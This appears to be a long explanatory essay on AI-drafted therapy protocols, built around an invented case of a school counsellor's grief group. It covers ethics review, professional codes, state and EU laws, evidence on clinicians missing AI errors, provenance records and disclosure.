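If the counsellor runs the group once, purely to help these pupils, it isn't research and no ethics board has to see the plan. It probably isn't ordinary practice either, because that requires a reasonable expectation of success, which needs more support than a draft that looks sensible. It is best described as innovative practice. The commission's remedy for innovative practice depends on a committee that can insist on a study, and few schools have such a committee.

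Suppose the counsellor runs the group three times and uses questionnaires to learn whether it works. Many ethics boards would class this as local evaluation if the aim is to decide whether this school should keep the group, but it is research if the aim is to find out whether the programme helps bereaved teenagers in general. The federal office that oversees the Common Rule has advised that a plan to publish doesn't by itself make a project research. Tracking each pupil's distress to adjust that pupil's care is part of good practice, so the same questionnaire can be used for either practice or research.

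If the project is research, and the funder or institution follows the Common Rule, an ethics board must normally approve it first. The board would ask about parental permission, the pupils' own agreement, who should be excluded and what would make the counsellor stop. These are good questions, but a counsellor who runs the group once without measuring anything doesn't have to answer them, so the rules put more paperwork on the more careful counsellor. The knowledge gained would also be modest, because three groups are too few to rule out serious harm.

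Posting the draft online for other schools is neither practice nor research, because the counsellor is treating nobody and collecting no data, so the Belmont Report and the Common Rule don't apply. But it could expose far more pupils to the therapy than the other two uses combined, and each school that downloads the file again begins with a single group that no board has to review.

Tying review to scale would work better than requiring board approval for every new idea, because therapists improvise daily and boards are already busy. Under such a rule, a practitioner could try a cautious new design with a few consenting clients but would need a study before passing it on.

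### What professional codes require

Professional codes fill part of this gap. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to base their work on established scientific and professional knowledge. Standard 10.01(b) covers treatments "for which generally recognized techniques and procedures have not been established". A psychologist who offers one must tell the client that the treatment is still being developed and that taking part is voluntary, and must explain the risks and alternatives.

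The standard clearly allows new treatments, but it is less clear which treatments it covers. The safer reading is that it applies whenever the programme as a whole is untested. A practitioner could argue that the special duty never arises because breathing exercises, retelling and group sharing are each generally recognised, but this repeats the argument from tested components and fails for the same reason.

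Counsellors have a looser rule. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code asks them to use techniques that are "grounded in theory and/or have an empirical or scientific foundation", and to explain the risks and benefits of innovative ones. The first requirement is very easy to meet, because a theory is enough and an AI assistant can supply one for almost anything. The code also forbids techniques that substantial evidence suggests are harmful. This is more useful here because it gives the counsellor a reason to look up debriefing before running the retelling sessions.

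The code for behaviour analysts, who often work with autistic children, has the strictest wording. It requires scientifically supported procedures and informed consent before any intervention, according to Twyman's *Ethical Considerations When Using Generative AI in Behavior Analytic Research and Practice*. This need not rule out new designs, because behaviour analysts routinely measure each client's behaviour before and during treatment and can run a small single-case test. Twyman also suggests that generative AI could simulate interventions and predict their outcomes before anyone uses them. Such a simulation shouldn't count as scientific support, given how badly models forecast the effect of a cash payment on vaccination.

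The American Psychological Association issued ethical guidance on AI for health service psychologists in 2025. One of its divisions, the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, published more detailed guidance in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, which comes from a work group and is not association policy, says that the professional keeps final responsibility for a decision, whatever informed it. It advises psychologists to think a case through before consulting a model, and to analyse the output critically instead of treating it as a draft that needs light editing. It also notes that a psychologist who cannot name what is missing from the output will not notice the omission.

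The counsellor's request left out how the pupil died. A plan for classmates after a suicide should differ from one after a road accident, but nothing in the eight agendas would reveal that the assistant didn't know the cause of death. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) lists missing case-specific information as one of the main reasons AI output goes wrong. It also warns that an overconfident therapist may adopt the AI's plan instead of making their own, so that anything absent from the client's records can't influence treatment.

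### What a client should be told

Taken together, the codes suggest a short list of things the pupils and their parents need to know before agreeing:

- The programme is new, and nobody has tested it as a whole.
- Three of the eight meetings involve describing the death in detail, which may distress some pupils.
- Other help is available, including a plain support group and individual meetings.
- A pupil can sit out any session or leave altogether, without penalty.
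- The counsellor will check every week whether anyone is getting worse, and will stop the retelling if so.

Clients may also want to know that an AI drafted the programme, but a parent could easily care more about whether anyone has tested it.

The assistant's draft included a letter to parents, which needs to give this information in plain words. To explain the risk, the counsellor might write, "In trials with adults, a single session of talking through a traumatic event did not prevent later problems, and it may have made some people worse." This accurately summarises the debriefing research. If the counsellor feels uncomfortable sending it, that is a good reason to remove the retelling.

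Because the pupils are 14, the counsellor would normally seek a parent's permission as well as the pupil's own agreement. Voluntary participation is also harder to guarantee in a group than in individual therapy, because staying away may look disloyal if all of a dead boy's friends are going. The counsellor can ask pupils to keep what they hear private but can't make them, and parents should know this too.

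Consent is a limited safeguard because most parents can't judge whether retelling is a good idea, and they tend to trust the school. An honest letter lets them refuse, but it doesn't make a risky programme safer for children whose parents agree.

### The Illinois law

In August 2025 Illinois enacted Public Act 104-0054, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. It bars them from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, interact with clients in therapeutic communication, detect emotions or mental states, or generate treatment plans or recommendations "without review and approval by the licensed professional". The penalty for a violation can reach $10,000.

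The professional may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary support, such as keeping records and organising outside resources, but must take full responsibility for the output. The client must give written consent if AI processes a recorded or transcribed session for supplementary support. The Act does not require this consent when AI drafts a plan from the therapist's own description.

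Finding a published protocol is clearly allowed, because the Act lists "identifying and organizing external resources" as a supplementary task. Whether AI may draft a new treatment plan is less clear. The Act permits AI only for administrative or supplementary support, and neither list mentions writing treatment plans, so a strict reading could rule this out. But that would leave the clause about review and approval with no purpose, so the more natural reading is that AI may draft a plan if a professional approves it. The Act does not distinguish between a plan that lightly adapts a tested programme and an entirely new one.

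It is less clear how the Act applies to handouts. Its definition of therapeutic communication includes written interactions that provide "therapeutic strategies, or interventions", but if a therapist gives a client an AI-written worksheet, it's debatable whether the AI or the therapist is communicating. Szoke, Pridgen and Held, in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104-0054*, class AI-generated psychoeducation as a grey area that may be permissible if it is clearly supplementary and a clinician reviews it. They also ask whether a description of homework in a session summary is a therapeutic communication if the AI is repeating the therapist's own words.

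The Act's application to the running example is uncertain in two more ways. Its list of licensed professionals does not name school counsellors, but the list ends with anyone else the state authorises to provide therapy, so it may include them. The Act also exempts educational resources that are available to the public and don't claim to offer therapy. The counsellor's draft might qualify for this exemption once posted online under a title such as "Coping with loss: eight lessons", although the same eight agendas would need a professional's approval if a therapist used them in a clinic.

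Szoke and colleagues point out that the Act has no mechanism for deciding whether a tool is safe and effective and no explicit exemption for research, which could discourage the studies needed to find out. They propose evidence standards modelled on those that Chambless and Hollon wrote for therapies. These would help with software that treats clients directly but fit co-design less well, because an assistant could pass every test on the plans researchers chose and still write a new plan that nobody has tested.

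### The laws that followed

Five more states had joined Illinois and Nevada in restricting AI therapy by mid-2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Most of these laws are mainly about chatbots, but several also affect therapists who use AI to plan treatment.

| State | Takes effect | Rule most relevant to an AI-drafted plan |
|---|---|---|
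| Illinois | August 2025 | A licensed professional must review and approve it |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | A professional may use AI tools but must review and approve any mental health services |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | None; the law stops AI systems from posing as qualified professionals |
| Maine | 29 July 2026 | None; the law stops AI from providing therapy itself |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | A regulated professional must review and approve it |
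| Rhode Island | 1 January 2027 | AI may not make treatment plans independently |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) fixes one of the problems in Illinois by allowing research under a registered ethics board. It also requires therapists to tell new clients about the limits on AI. The act doesn't make professionals liable for AI system failures attributable to the developer. It is unclear how that would apply to a bad treatment plan, since the professional had a duty to review it. A court would have to decide whether a missing warning was the developer's defect or the therapist's oversight.

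The Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) allows FDA-authorised software that a professional recommends, as well as approved studies. It also calls for a report from the state's AI advisory council by 15 January 2027 on whether further legislation is needed. Nevada's 2025 law, unusually, deals with schools, and bars public schools from using AI to perform a counsellor's duties concerning pupils' mental health. It is debatable whether this would cover using AI to draft a programme that the counsellor then leads.

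According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *States crack down on AI for behavioral health care* (2025), Texas has required providers since September 2025 to check AI recommendations based on a patient's record for accuracy before adding them to the electronic file. This check could miss a bad treatment plan that describes the patient accurately.

California nearly adopted a law similar to Illinois's. SB 903 would have barred AI from generating treatment plans without professional review, and it passed in final votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the restrictions were too broad, including a requirement for direct approval of routine screening results.

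Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. But he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians who disagree with such software. Under that bill, an employer could not have punished a worker solely for overriding the software's output or for relying on it, according to an analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have had to rule on clinical standards. The veto matters for review because a therapist may find it hard to reject a planning tool's output when their clinic has bought the tool and expects everyone to use it.

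None of these laws requires evidence that the approved plan works. They regulate who makes the decision, as licensing law always has, and leave the quality of the decision to the professional. A therapist in Illinois or Colorado who carefully reads and approves the eight agendas has apparently complied, even if no version of the programme has ever helped anyone. Legislators had a decent reason not to go further, since requiring trial evidence for every plan would outlaw a good deal of ordinary therapy. But the laws as written make nearly all the protection depend on one person's review.

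### How many errors reviewers catch

The therapists whom Kuang and colleagues interviewed were confident that they could correct an AI's mistakes. Experiments with doctors give reason to doubt it.

In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues ran the experiment most like checking a draft. They asked 20 primary care doctors to answer 18 simulated patient messages with the help of AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

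Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer's suggestions, seems to persist despite training. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. In results first released in 2025, those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received only sound advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since the advice was flawed on only half the cases, the drop in accuracy on those cases was presumably about twice that.

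This trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none. A 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues made that comparison with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them an explanation of the model's reasoning did not significantly help. This suggests that an assistant's rationale may not alert a reviewer to a bad plan.

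Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced readers were both correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the least experienced and 45% for the most experienced. Practitioners who consult an assistant because a problem is unfamiliar are therefore the most likely to be misled by it.

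Mental health care has less evidence of this kind. Maia Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave recommendations from a machine-learning system to 220 clinicians who prescribe antidepressants. The recommendations didn't improve their choices overall, and the clinicians chose worse than they did alone when a wrong recommendation came with a certain kind of simple explanation.

A draft also influences the parts that a reviewer rewrites. When six cancer doctors edited GPT-4's replies to simulated patient questions, their finished replies were closer to the drafts than to the replies they wrote from scratch (Shan Chen and colleagues, 2024). The school counsellor appeared to edit actively, moving the breathing exercise and changing some phrases, but kept the three weeks of retelling because they were already in the draft.

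Reviewing a therapy protocol is easier than the task in these experiments in some respects and harder in others. The participants worked under time pressure on simulated patients, while a counsellor can read a draft several times over a weekend. But most of the experiments involved single decisions or short messages, which are simpler than an eight-week programme, and every planted error had a known right answer that the reviewer could have found. The main problem with the grief group is that nobody knows how it affects bereaved teenagers, and a reviewer could not learn this even by catching every factual mistake.

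The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy recommends thinking first and consulting the AI afterwards. This may help, but the evidence is mixed. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer first seems to make people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes, partly because they become more attached to their own answers, even wrong ones.

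### Why expert review is still worth having

The strongest argument for review is that removing it would make things worse. Even if reviewers catch only a third of serious errors, a third fewer reach clients. Reviewers can also do well when their field recognises the error, as when the two physiotherapists marked down the AI-written programme for the reconstructed knee. However, they were looking for faults in someone else's work, and a tired practitioner who asked for the draft and wants to use it is worse placed to find them.

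A practitioner also has knowledge that no trial or regulator could supply. The counsellor knows which pupils were close to the dead classmate, can see who goes quiet in the fourth meeting, and can stop the meetings. Unlike the assistant, the counsellor can lose a licence or a job for carrying on regardless. These are good reasons to have a professional supervise delivery, but they don't show that the same professional can judge the design by reading it.

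A reviewer's contribution probably depends on how far their expertise exceeds the model's. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination usually did better than people alone. It outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when they weren't. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions, which is mildly encouraging for co-design. As assistants improve, a generalist's approval will lose its value sooner than a specialist's.

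A second reviewer helps only if they catch errors the first one misses. If each of two people independently caught a third of the errors, together they would catch 1 − (2/3)² = 56%. Two school counsellors with the same training would catch fewer, because they would tend to miss the same problems. A specialist in childhood bereavement would be a better second reviewer. In a half-hour phone call, the specialist would probably ask how the pupil died, which classmates were already struggling, and why the group needs to retell the death at all.

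## Recording and disclosing how a protocol was made

The specialist on the phone might also ask where the three weeks of retelling came from, and the counsellor could say only that an assistant suggested them. The colleague at the neighbouring school would know even less, because nothing in the file shows that an AI wrote the programme or that no pupil has ever attended the group.

Provenance is the record of where a protocol's parts came from, who or what changed them, and how far anyone has tested the result. It differs from authorship credit, which names the people who deserve recognition for a text and must answer for it. A counsellor can be the only named author of a programme that an AI assistant mostly wrote. Provenance also differs from a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in AI-written text that software can detect. At best, a watermark shows that a model produced the words. It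 can't show which research, if any, a breathing exercise came from. Provenance supplies some of the information a client needs to consent to taking part, but colleagues and researchers need it too.

### Two separate facts

Whether an AI helped to write a protocol and whether anyone has tested it are separate facts. Debriefing, for example, spread untested without any help from AI, while *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-drafted messages to patients. A label that mentions only AI could make people distrust an accurate AI translation of a tested exercise, and the lack of one could make them trust an untested course that a colleague wrote without AI.

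For most clients, the lack of testing should matter more than the AI's role, because it affects whether the therapy is likely to help or hurt them. But the AI's role may still matter to a parent who wants to know whether the counsellor typed details about their child into a commercial product, or who feels that grieving children deserve a person's own words. Clients seem to differ widely in how much they care. Before the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, 49% of participants preferred feedback from a human therapist and 37% had no preference. After treatment, the researchers offered to tell each participant who had actually written their feedback, and only about 20% wanted to know. The participants had volunteered for a study whose advertising mentioned AI, so clients in general may care more.

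A colleague who adopts the protocol needs to know that it hasn't been tested, so they can be cautious. They also need to know that an AI helped design it, so they can look up every reference and avoid being swayed by a fluent rationale.

A supervisor, by contrast, has to judge the practitioner. If a trainee brings a well-argued treatment plan to supervision, the supervisor needs to know which arguments are the trainee's own. A trainee who can't explain why retelling comes after the skills lessons would struggle to decide when to stop the retelling. The AI's share in the plan therefore matters to the supervisor even if the plan follows a tested manual.

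Researchers need the most detail. They would have to know which version pupils received to test the grief group, and they would want the original request and the name of the model used to find related drafts.

### What TIDieR covers

Health researchers already have a standard form for describing an intervention, the Template for Intervention Description and Replication (TIDieR). *Better reporting of interventions* (Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) presents the template, which drew on a survey of 90 experts and was designed to let other people repeat what a trial had tested. Published descriptions were often too incomplete for that. The paper cites an analysis of 137 non-drug interventions, of which only 39% were adequately described in print. Asking the trials' authors for more information raised the figure to 59%.

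TIDieR has 12 items, and the counsellor could fill in the first eight from the draft almost at once. These cover the intervention's brief name, rationale, materials, procedures, provider, mode of delivery (for example, face to face in a group), location, and schedule and dose. The other four cover tailoring to individuals, changes during the study, plans for checking fidelity, and the fidelity achieved. Hoffmann and colleagues report that published descriptions most often omit the materials. The assistant wrote handouts without being asked, so in this respect the draft is better documented than many tested interventions.

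The form would still leave out most of the draft's history. The fifth item covers the training of the person who runs the group but has no space for who designed it. The tenth covers changes made during a study, or since a published protocol or pilot, so it would not record the counsellor's decision to move the breathing exercise before the first meeting. The second covers the rationale but not its source.

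TIDieR has no item for recording whether anyone has tested the intervention. This is reasonable when the form accompanies a study report, as it normally does, because the report includes the results. But a completed form for a programme that has never been studied could easily make the programme look more established than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their items as a minimum and encourage authors to add whatever else a reader needs, so a practitioner could add lines on origin and testing.

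### What journals ask for

Medical journals have fairly consistent rules on AI. According to *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires authors to disclose AI assistance and holds people accountable for the work, and the Committee on Publication Ethics does not accept an AI system as an author. The reporting standards CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI apply to trials of interventions that involve AI, but they might not cover a trial of the grief group, because its pupils never use the assistant.

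These rules are mainly about papers, so an accurate declaration can still omit what a therapist would want to know. The formal AI declaration in the paper by Hlynsson and colleagues mentions only Claude, which they used to edit the language. The models that wrote to patients appear in the methods section. *Protocol of the digital long COVID study*, which describes a trial of a 12-week programme, is more helpful because it comes with a completed TIDieR checklist and a statement that its authors used AI for translation checks, language and literature searching, but not for "conceptual tasks". Ruling out conceptual tasks is close to what a therapist needs, although a literature search can also influence a design through the studies it finds or misses.

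The most relevant reporting guideline is the GAMER statement of 2025, on generative AI in medical research. *Reporting guideline for the use of generative artificial intelligence* describes how 51 experts from 26 countries agreed on nine items:

- a general declaration of AI use
- details of the tool
- how the researchers prompted it
- its role in the study
- any new model they developed
- which sections of the manuscript it helped with
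- how they verified the content
- data privacy
- the effect on the conclusions

Several of GAMER's items would suit a therapy protocol, especially those on the tool's role and the checks on its output. But GAMER, like TIDieR, has no item on whether the intervention itself has been tested.

A checklist for writers of health guidelines shows how informative a record of AI's contribution can be. *GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence* reports that a language model suggested 149 items. The research team removed 117, modified 19 and added 17 of its own, which left 49. These figures show that 32 of the 49 items began with the model and that people rejected more than three quarters of its suggestions. A statement that the team used AI and reviewed the output would have been much less useful. The record does not show whether the checklist leads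 to better guidelines, which would need a separate test.

Many declarations may be closer to the vague version. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, a study of reviews that declare AI use, calls for descriptions of each task and of how people verified the output, and for journals to consider whether such statements have become "minimal compliance artefacts". Another checklist is unlikely to solve this, since *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* found that 27 AI-specific checklists for health research were published between 2020 and 2025. These checklists also don't bind a counsellor who emails a file to a colleague.

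### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies outside journals. Its transparency duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, took effect on 2 August 2026. Three of them could affect an AI-drafted therapy.

In the EU, companies must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, unless it is obvious. The Commission's guidance, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that this rule covers only direct interaction, without a human intermediary. If the counsellor worked in the EU, the rule would therefore not give the pupils a right to know that an assistant had designed their group.

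Companies must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can read, as far as this is technically feasible. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave them until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems on the market before August. The duty doesn't cover standard editing or output that leaves the user's text substantially unchanged. Agendas that the counsellor wrote and an assistant tidied up may therefore need no mark, but the mark is required if the assistant composes all eight. Even a mark that survived copying and retyping would show only that a machine wrote the text.

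The third duty requires organisations and professionals who use AI to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, including public health. A handout for ten pupils is presumably not published in this sense, but the programme might qualify if the counsellor posted it online as advice on grief. A broad exemption covers text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The Commission's guidance defines review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and excludes spell-checking. A counsellor who had thought carefully about each agenda could probably publish without a label.

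Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission approved the content of more detailed guidelines on 20 July 2026, but they apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose that a therapy is untested, so that is up to the practitioner.

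### A provenance statement for the grief group

A statement for the counsellor's draft could fit on one page. The dates below are invented, like the case itself.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Testing | **None.** Nobody has run this programme, and no study has tested it as a whole. |
| Version | 0.2, 12 November 2026. Version 0.1 is the assistant's original draft, available on request. |
| Model and date | Product name and full model version, as shown on screen on 9 November 2026. |
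| Request | An eight-session group for 14-year-olds, two weeks after a classmate's death. The request did not mention the cause of death, who was close to the pupil or who was already struggling, and did not ask for a tested programme. |
| What the assistant did | Chose the components, their order and the length of the programme. Wrote the agendas, handouts and letter to parents. |
| What people changed | The counsellor reworded a few phrases and moved the breathing exercise to meeting 1. |
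| Source of the skills lessons (meetings 2 and 3) | The assistant named none. WISE Teens, a similar course for whole classes, did not help pupils of this age and may have made some worse. |
| Source of the retelling (meetings 4 to 6) | The assistant named none. It resembles exposure therapy, which has good evidence for individuals with PTSD, and debriefing, which does not prevent PTSD and may harm some people. |
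| Source of the memories and goodbyes (meetings 7 and 8) | The assistant named none. The counsellor has not searched for trials. |
| Source of the peer sharing (all meetings) | The assistant named none. The counsellor has not searched for trials. |
| Review | The school counsellor read the whole draft. No specialist in childhood bereavement has seen it. |
| If a pupil gets worse | Stop the retelling, get that pupil help, and tell the counsellor (name, email, telephone), who will write to everyone with a copy. |

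Testing comes first because it matters to every reader. "Untested draft" should also appear on each handout, since handouts get separated from cover pages.

If the counsellor went back and asked the assistant for references to replace "The assistant named none", those references would not be where the component came from. Some might not exist, and others might describe a real trial of something quite different. The counsellor should list a study only after opening it and checking what it tested.

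The record should include the counsellor's request to the assistant because it shows what information the assistant lacked. A colleague whose pupils have lost a classmate to suicide could see from it that nobody designed the group with suicide in mind. Before sharing the request, the counsellor should remove anything that could identify the pupil.

Model names are easy to get wrong. Hlynsson and colleagues switched from a model they call "o4" to GPT-5.1 during their trial, but "o4" could mean either GPT-4o or o4-mini, both of which are OpenAI models. Copying the full name from the screen on the day of use avoids this ambiguity.

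A statement that AI-drafted material was "reviewed" is also more informative if it includes what the reviewer looked for and what they changed. In the same trial, a licensed psychologist read every AI-drafted message before it went to a patient and altered none. The messages may all have been good, or the psychologist may have approved them too readily, and "psychologist-reviewed" is accurate either way.

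If the colleague removes the retelling, the result is a new version with its own number, and the earlier history should stay attached. Numbers below 1.0 could be reserved for untested protocols, a convention familiar to many software developers.

Such a page depends on the honesty of the person filling it in, and a neat table with a version number could make the programme look more official. It helps to trace copies of one file, but not the similar drafts that other counsellors get from the same model. Still, it would take the counsellor perhaps half an hour and would give the colleague a good reason to be cautious.

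### What an AI label does to treatment

Disclosing that AI helped write a therapy might make people think less of it. The trial by Hlynsson and colleagues is the most direct test of this, because it varied the true source and the stated source of feedback separately.

The participants were 263 Swedish-speaking adults with social anxiety, out of a planned 480. Most had access to a nine-week internet course of cognitive behavioural therapy, based on a self-help manual. Participants in four of the six arms also received written feedback about once a week. The researchers told half of these people the truth about its source and misled the rest. Everyone had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. At the end, those who received feedback rated its likely author from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

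| Arm | People | Average rating of the source |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback, described as AI | 44 | 22 |
| AI feedback, described as human | 44 | 35 |
| Human feedback, described as human | 45 | 58 |
| Human feedback, described as AI | 43 | 30 |
| Course without feedback | 44 | – |
| Waiting list | 43 | – |

The main outcome was a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, on which participants started at about 40. The course clearly helped, since people who took it finished 13.6 points below those on the waiting list. AI feedback left people 1.15 points worse off than human feedback, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.6 points better to 5.9 worse. Because that interval extended past the 3.3-point disadvantage that Hlynsson and colleagues had decided would be acceptable, they could not establish that AI feedback was as good.

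Telling people that an AI, rather than a human, had written their feedback made no detectable difference. Those told it was an AI finished 0.7 points better off, and both groups reported a similar working relationship with whoever was writing to them. Lower expectations of AI did not visibly worsen results, even though 74% of those screened before the trial had rated the treatment as more credible with human feedback and only 14% as more credible with AI feedback.

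This is encouraging for disclosure, but the trial could have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for the label's effect ran from 5.5 points better (0.50 SD) to 4.1 points worse (0.37 SD), and only 96 of the 176 people in the feedback arms supplied a final score. Many participants also didn't believe the label. Those who received AI feedback described as human rated it 35 on average, closer to AI than to human. People who know that a study may deceive them have good reason to be sceptical, and a label from a therapist they trust would probably affect them more.

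The feedback may also have had little effect. People who took the course without it did about as well, although only 20 of those 44 supplied final scores. If feedback adds almost nothing, neither its source nor its label can make much difference. Everyone took the same course, so the trial tested a label on the feedback rather than on the design of the therapy.

### What it does to trust

Studies of opinions find larger effects than this study of outcomes. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) had 830 Americans read replies to 18 scenes from couple therapy. For each scene, readers saw either a therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, chosen at random, then rated it and guessed who had written it. They guessed correctly for 56% of therapists' replies and 51% of ChatGPT's, little better than chance. On a scale from 5 to 35, they rated ChatGPT's replies 27.7 on average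 and therapists' replies 26.1.

Readers' ratings depended more on who they believed had written a reply than on who had written it. They rated replies 29.5 when they attributed them to a therapist and 23.8 when they attributed them to ChatGPT. They gave the lowest ratings, 22.7, to therapists' replies that they mistook for ChatGPT's.

Hatch and colleagues didn't tell readers who had written each reply, so that gap of nearly 6 points doesn't show how much an AI label lowers ratings. Some readers probably guessed ChatGPT because they already disliked what they had read. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the data. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jain, Pareek and Carlbring in which ratings of human replies rose when the source was revealed, while those of AI replies hardly changed. That result suggests that disclosure mainly raises ratings of human work rather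 than lowering ratings of AI-written text.

People may judge the person who used the AI more harshly than they judge the text. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments on people and organisations that used AI at work, including professors and investment funds. Those who disclosed it were consistently trusted less than those who kept quiet. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not remove the effect. But people were trusted even less when someone else exposed their use of AI.

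None of those experiments involved therapy, but one real case resembles the counsellor's letter to parents. In February 2023 Vanderbilt University's education college emailed its students after a mass shooting at another university, and a line at the end credited ChatGPT with the wording. Students were angry, the college apologised, and two officials temporarily stepped back from their duties. People seem to have been offended by the use of a machine to console them, which the disclosure only revealed. A counsellor who would be embarrassed to disclose using AI for a letter about a dead child should write the letter personally.

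### Does disclosure do more harm than good?

These findings support a serious objection to requiring disclosure. If practitioners who admit to using AI lose trust, others will learn to hide it, and the rule will punish those who are honest. Disclosure could also weaken the treatment, because clients who expect less may improve less. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a trial in which patients with social anxiety took escitalopram, an antidepressant. The response rate among patients who believed it was an active placebo (a pill that causes side effects but doesn't treat the condition) was less than a third of the rate among those who knew what they were taking.

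The escitalopram result is worrying, but those patients wrongly believed that the pill would not treat them, which is much closer to being told that a programme is untested than to being told that an AI helped to write it. Disclosing that a programme is untested is more important, but may therefore also weaken the treatment more. No study described here has measured what happens when therapists tell clients this.

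Even if disclosure lowers clients' expectations, some of that drop is appropriate, because clients who expect an untested programme to work as well as a tested one are mistaken. A practitioner who doesn't correct them benefits from their mistake.

The worry about concealment is harder to answer. A practitioner loses more trust by being caught hiding AI use than by disclosing it, but this discourages hiding only if getting caught is likely enough. If getting caught loses twice as much trust as disclosure, hiding loses less trust on average whenever the chance of being caught is below one half, and for a worksheet the chance is probably far lower. Machine-readable marks may raise that chance. Until they do, practitioners won't disclose out of self-interest alone, and professional bodies would have to expect it of them.

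It would help to ask for the same statement with every protocol, whoever wrote it. Colleagues who write their own courses would then also have to say how they tested them, and many would have to say they hadn't. Practitioners who used AI might still lose some trust, as the experiments with compulsory disclosure suggest, but readers could judge a programme by its testing, which is a better guide than whether AI was involved.

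Clients should always hear that a programme is untested, but only people who adopt, supervise or study it need the full record. Whether to tell clients about the AI is harder to decide. It seems unnecessary for a translated breathing exercise, unless they ask. But when an assistant has chosen most of the programme, as in the grief group, the counsellor should tell clients, because some families would want to know and could easily find out later from the neighbouring school.

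## How an assistant should state uncertainty about a new design

The provenance statement for the grief group has "The assistant named none" beside every component, and the counsellor had to find out separately that nobody had tested the programme. An assistant could have supplied this information with the draft, while the counsellor was still deciding whether to use it.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

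A new design raises four questions, and a good answer to one is little help with the others.

1. **Is the evidence real?** The cited study has to exist, and it has to have found what the assistant claims.
2. **Does the combination work?** Separate trials of the parts can't show this.
3. **Does it suit these clients?** A programme that works for adults who sought help may fail with 14-year-olds in a school.
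4. **Could it harm someone?** A programme can help on average and still make a few people seriously worse.

If the assistant had cited a real trial of prolonged exposure and described it accurately, the counsellor could be sure of the first answer but would know no more about the other three.

Each question also needs a different response. The counsellor can answer the first in an afternoon by reading the papers, and can partly answer the third by finding out how the pupil died and which classmates are struggling. Only a trial can answer the second. The fourth would need an even larger trial, so in practice the counsellor has to watch for harm and be ready to stop.

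Small doubts about individual references also add up. If a draft has six references and each has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is unsound is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

### Calibration

An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the references it says are 90% likely to be real, nine in ten should be.

An assistant needs discrimination as well as calibration, meaning it should give higher confidence to the references that are real than to those that aren't. If 80% of its references are real and it labels every one "80% likely to be real", it is perfectly calibrated, but the counsellor can't tell which ones to check.

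Readers also need to be able to tell how confident the assistant is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 300 people how likely the answers of three older models were to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then matched the wording to each model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. People's judgements became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

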